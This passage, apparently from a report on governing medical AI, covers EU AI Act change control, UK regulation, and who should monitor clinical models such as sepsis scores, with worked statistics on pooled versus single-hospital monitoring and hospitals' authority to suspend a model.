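The EU AI Act has its own version of a change control plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be. EU device law has no directly matching concept, so a manufacturer could satisfy the AI Act's exception and still need its notified body to approve the same update.

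Great Britain's device law is based on older EU rules, under which manufacturers can certify some low-risk decision support themselves. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has announced plans to put more software in higher classes. Stronger surveillance duties for manufacturers took effect in June 2025. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have jointly published principles for change control plans. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it and companies use real products to work through regulatory problems.

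The National Health Service can restrict a product even when it is legal to sell. Yesil reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial instead of full adoption. A trial lets hospitals collect evidence before they depend on a tool, but it is useful only if somebody measures outcomes from the start.

### Who should do the monitoring

Manufacturers and hospitals each have only part of what monitoring requires. A manufacturer controls the model, knows when it changed, and can compare hundreds of sites, but it often can't see which patients fell ill. A hospital has those outcomes and knows about local changes such as a new scanner, but it often lacks the staff to analyse the data, and the manufacturer may not let it inspect the model. Researchers who interviewed hospital staff found that nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring.

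Part of the case for having manufacturers monitor performance is that they can pool data from many hospitals and so detect a decline sooner. Suppose a sepsis score's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 110 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A hospital with 50 cases a month collects that many in just over two months, while one with five a month needs almost two years. If 20 hospitals of that smaller size pooled their data, they would need a little over a month.

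Pooling has the opposite weakness when performance drops at only one site. If sensitivity at one of those 20 hospitals fell from 80% to 40%, the combined figure would fall only to 78%. The manufacturer would see little sign of the problem unless it also compared the hospitals. That comparison would be slow with five cases a month, and staff on the ward might notice the drop sooner.

Money and liability complicate the division of monitoring between manufacturers and hospitals. A manufacturer may lose sales if it publishes a decline in accuracy, and it can set the alarm threshold so that alarms are rare. Hospitals worry about paying to check somebody else's product and about becoming liable for what they find. Monitoring by an independent organisation such as ECRI reduces the conflict of interest, but the organisation still needs data from hospitals and details of each update from manufacturers.

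The AI Act will require manufacturers to run a monitoring system, and hospitals to follow the instructions for use, watch for problems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. This is a better starting point than leaving these duties to contracts, but it still depends on instructions that a small hospital can follow. For example, requiring monthly AUROC estimates would be useless at a site with five cases a month.

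The most workable arrangement would make the manufacturer responsible for measuring performance and require hospitals to supply outcomes in a standard form and separately report local changes such as new equipment. The manufacturer should pay most of the cost, since it sells the product and one analysis can serve every customer. An outside body would need access to the results, including those from sites where the model performed badly.

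Hospitals would still need the power to stop using a model without waiting for the manufacturer. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, raised this in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), asking "Who has the authority?" Each hospital has to name who can override a single output, who can suspend the model across a ward, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on. At Michigan in 2020, a committee could pause the sepsis alerts. A hospital without such a committee might have left them running while its staff argued about who should pause them.
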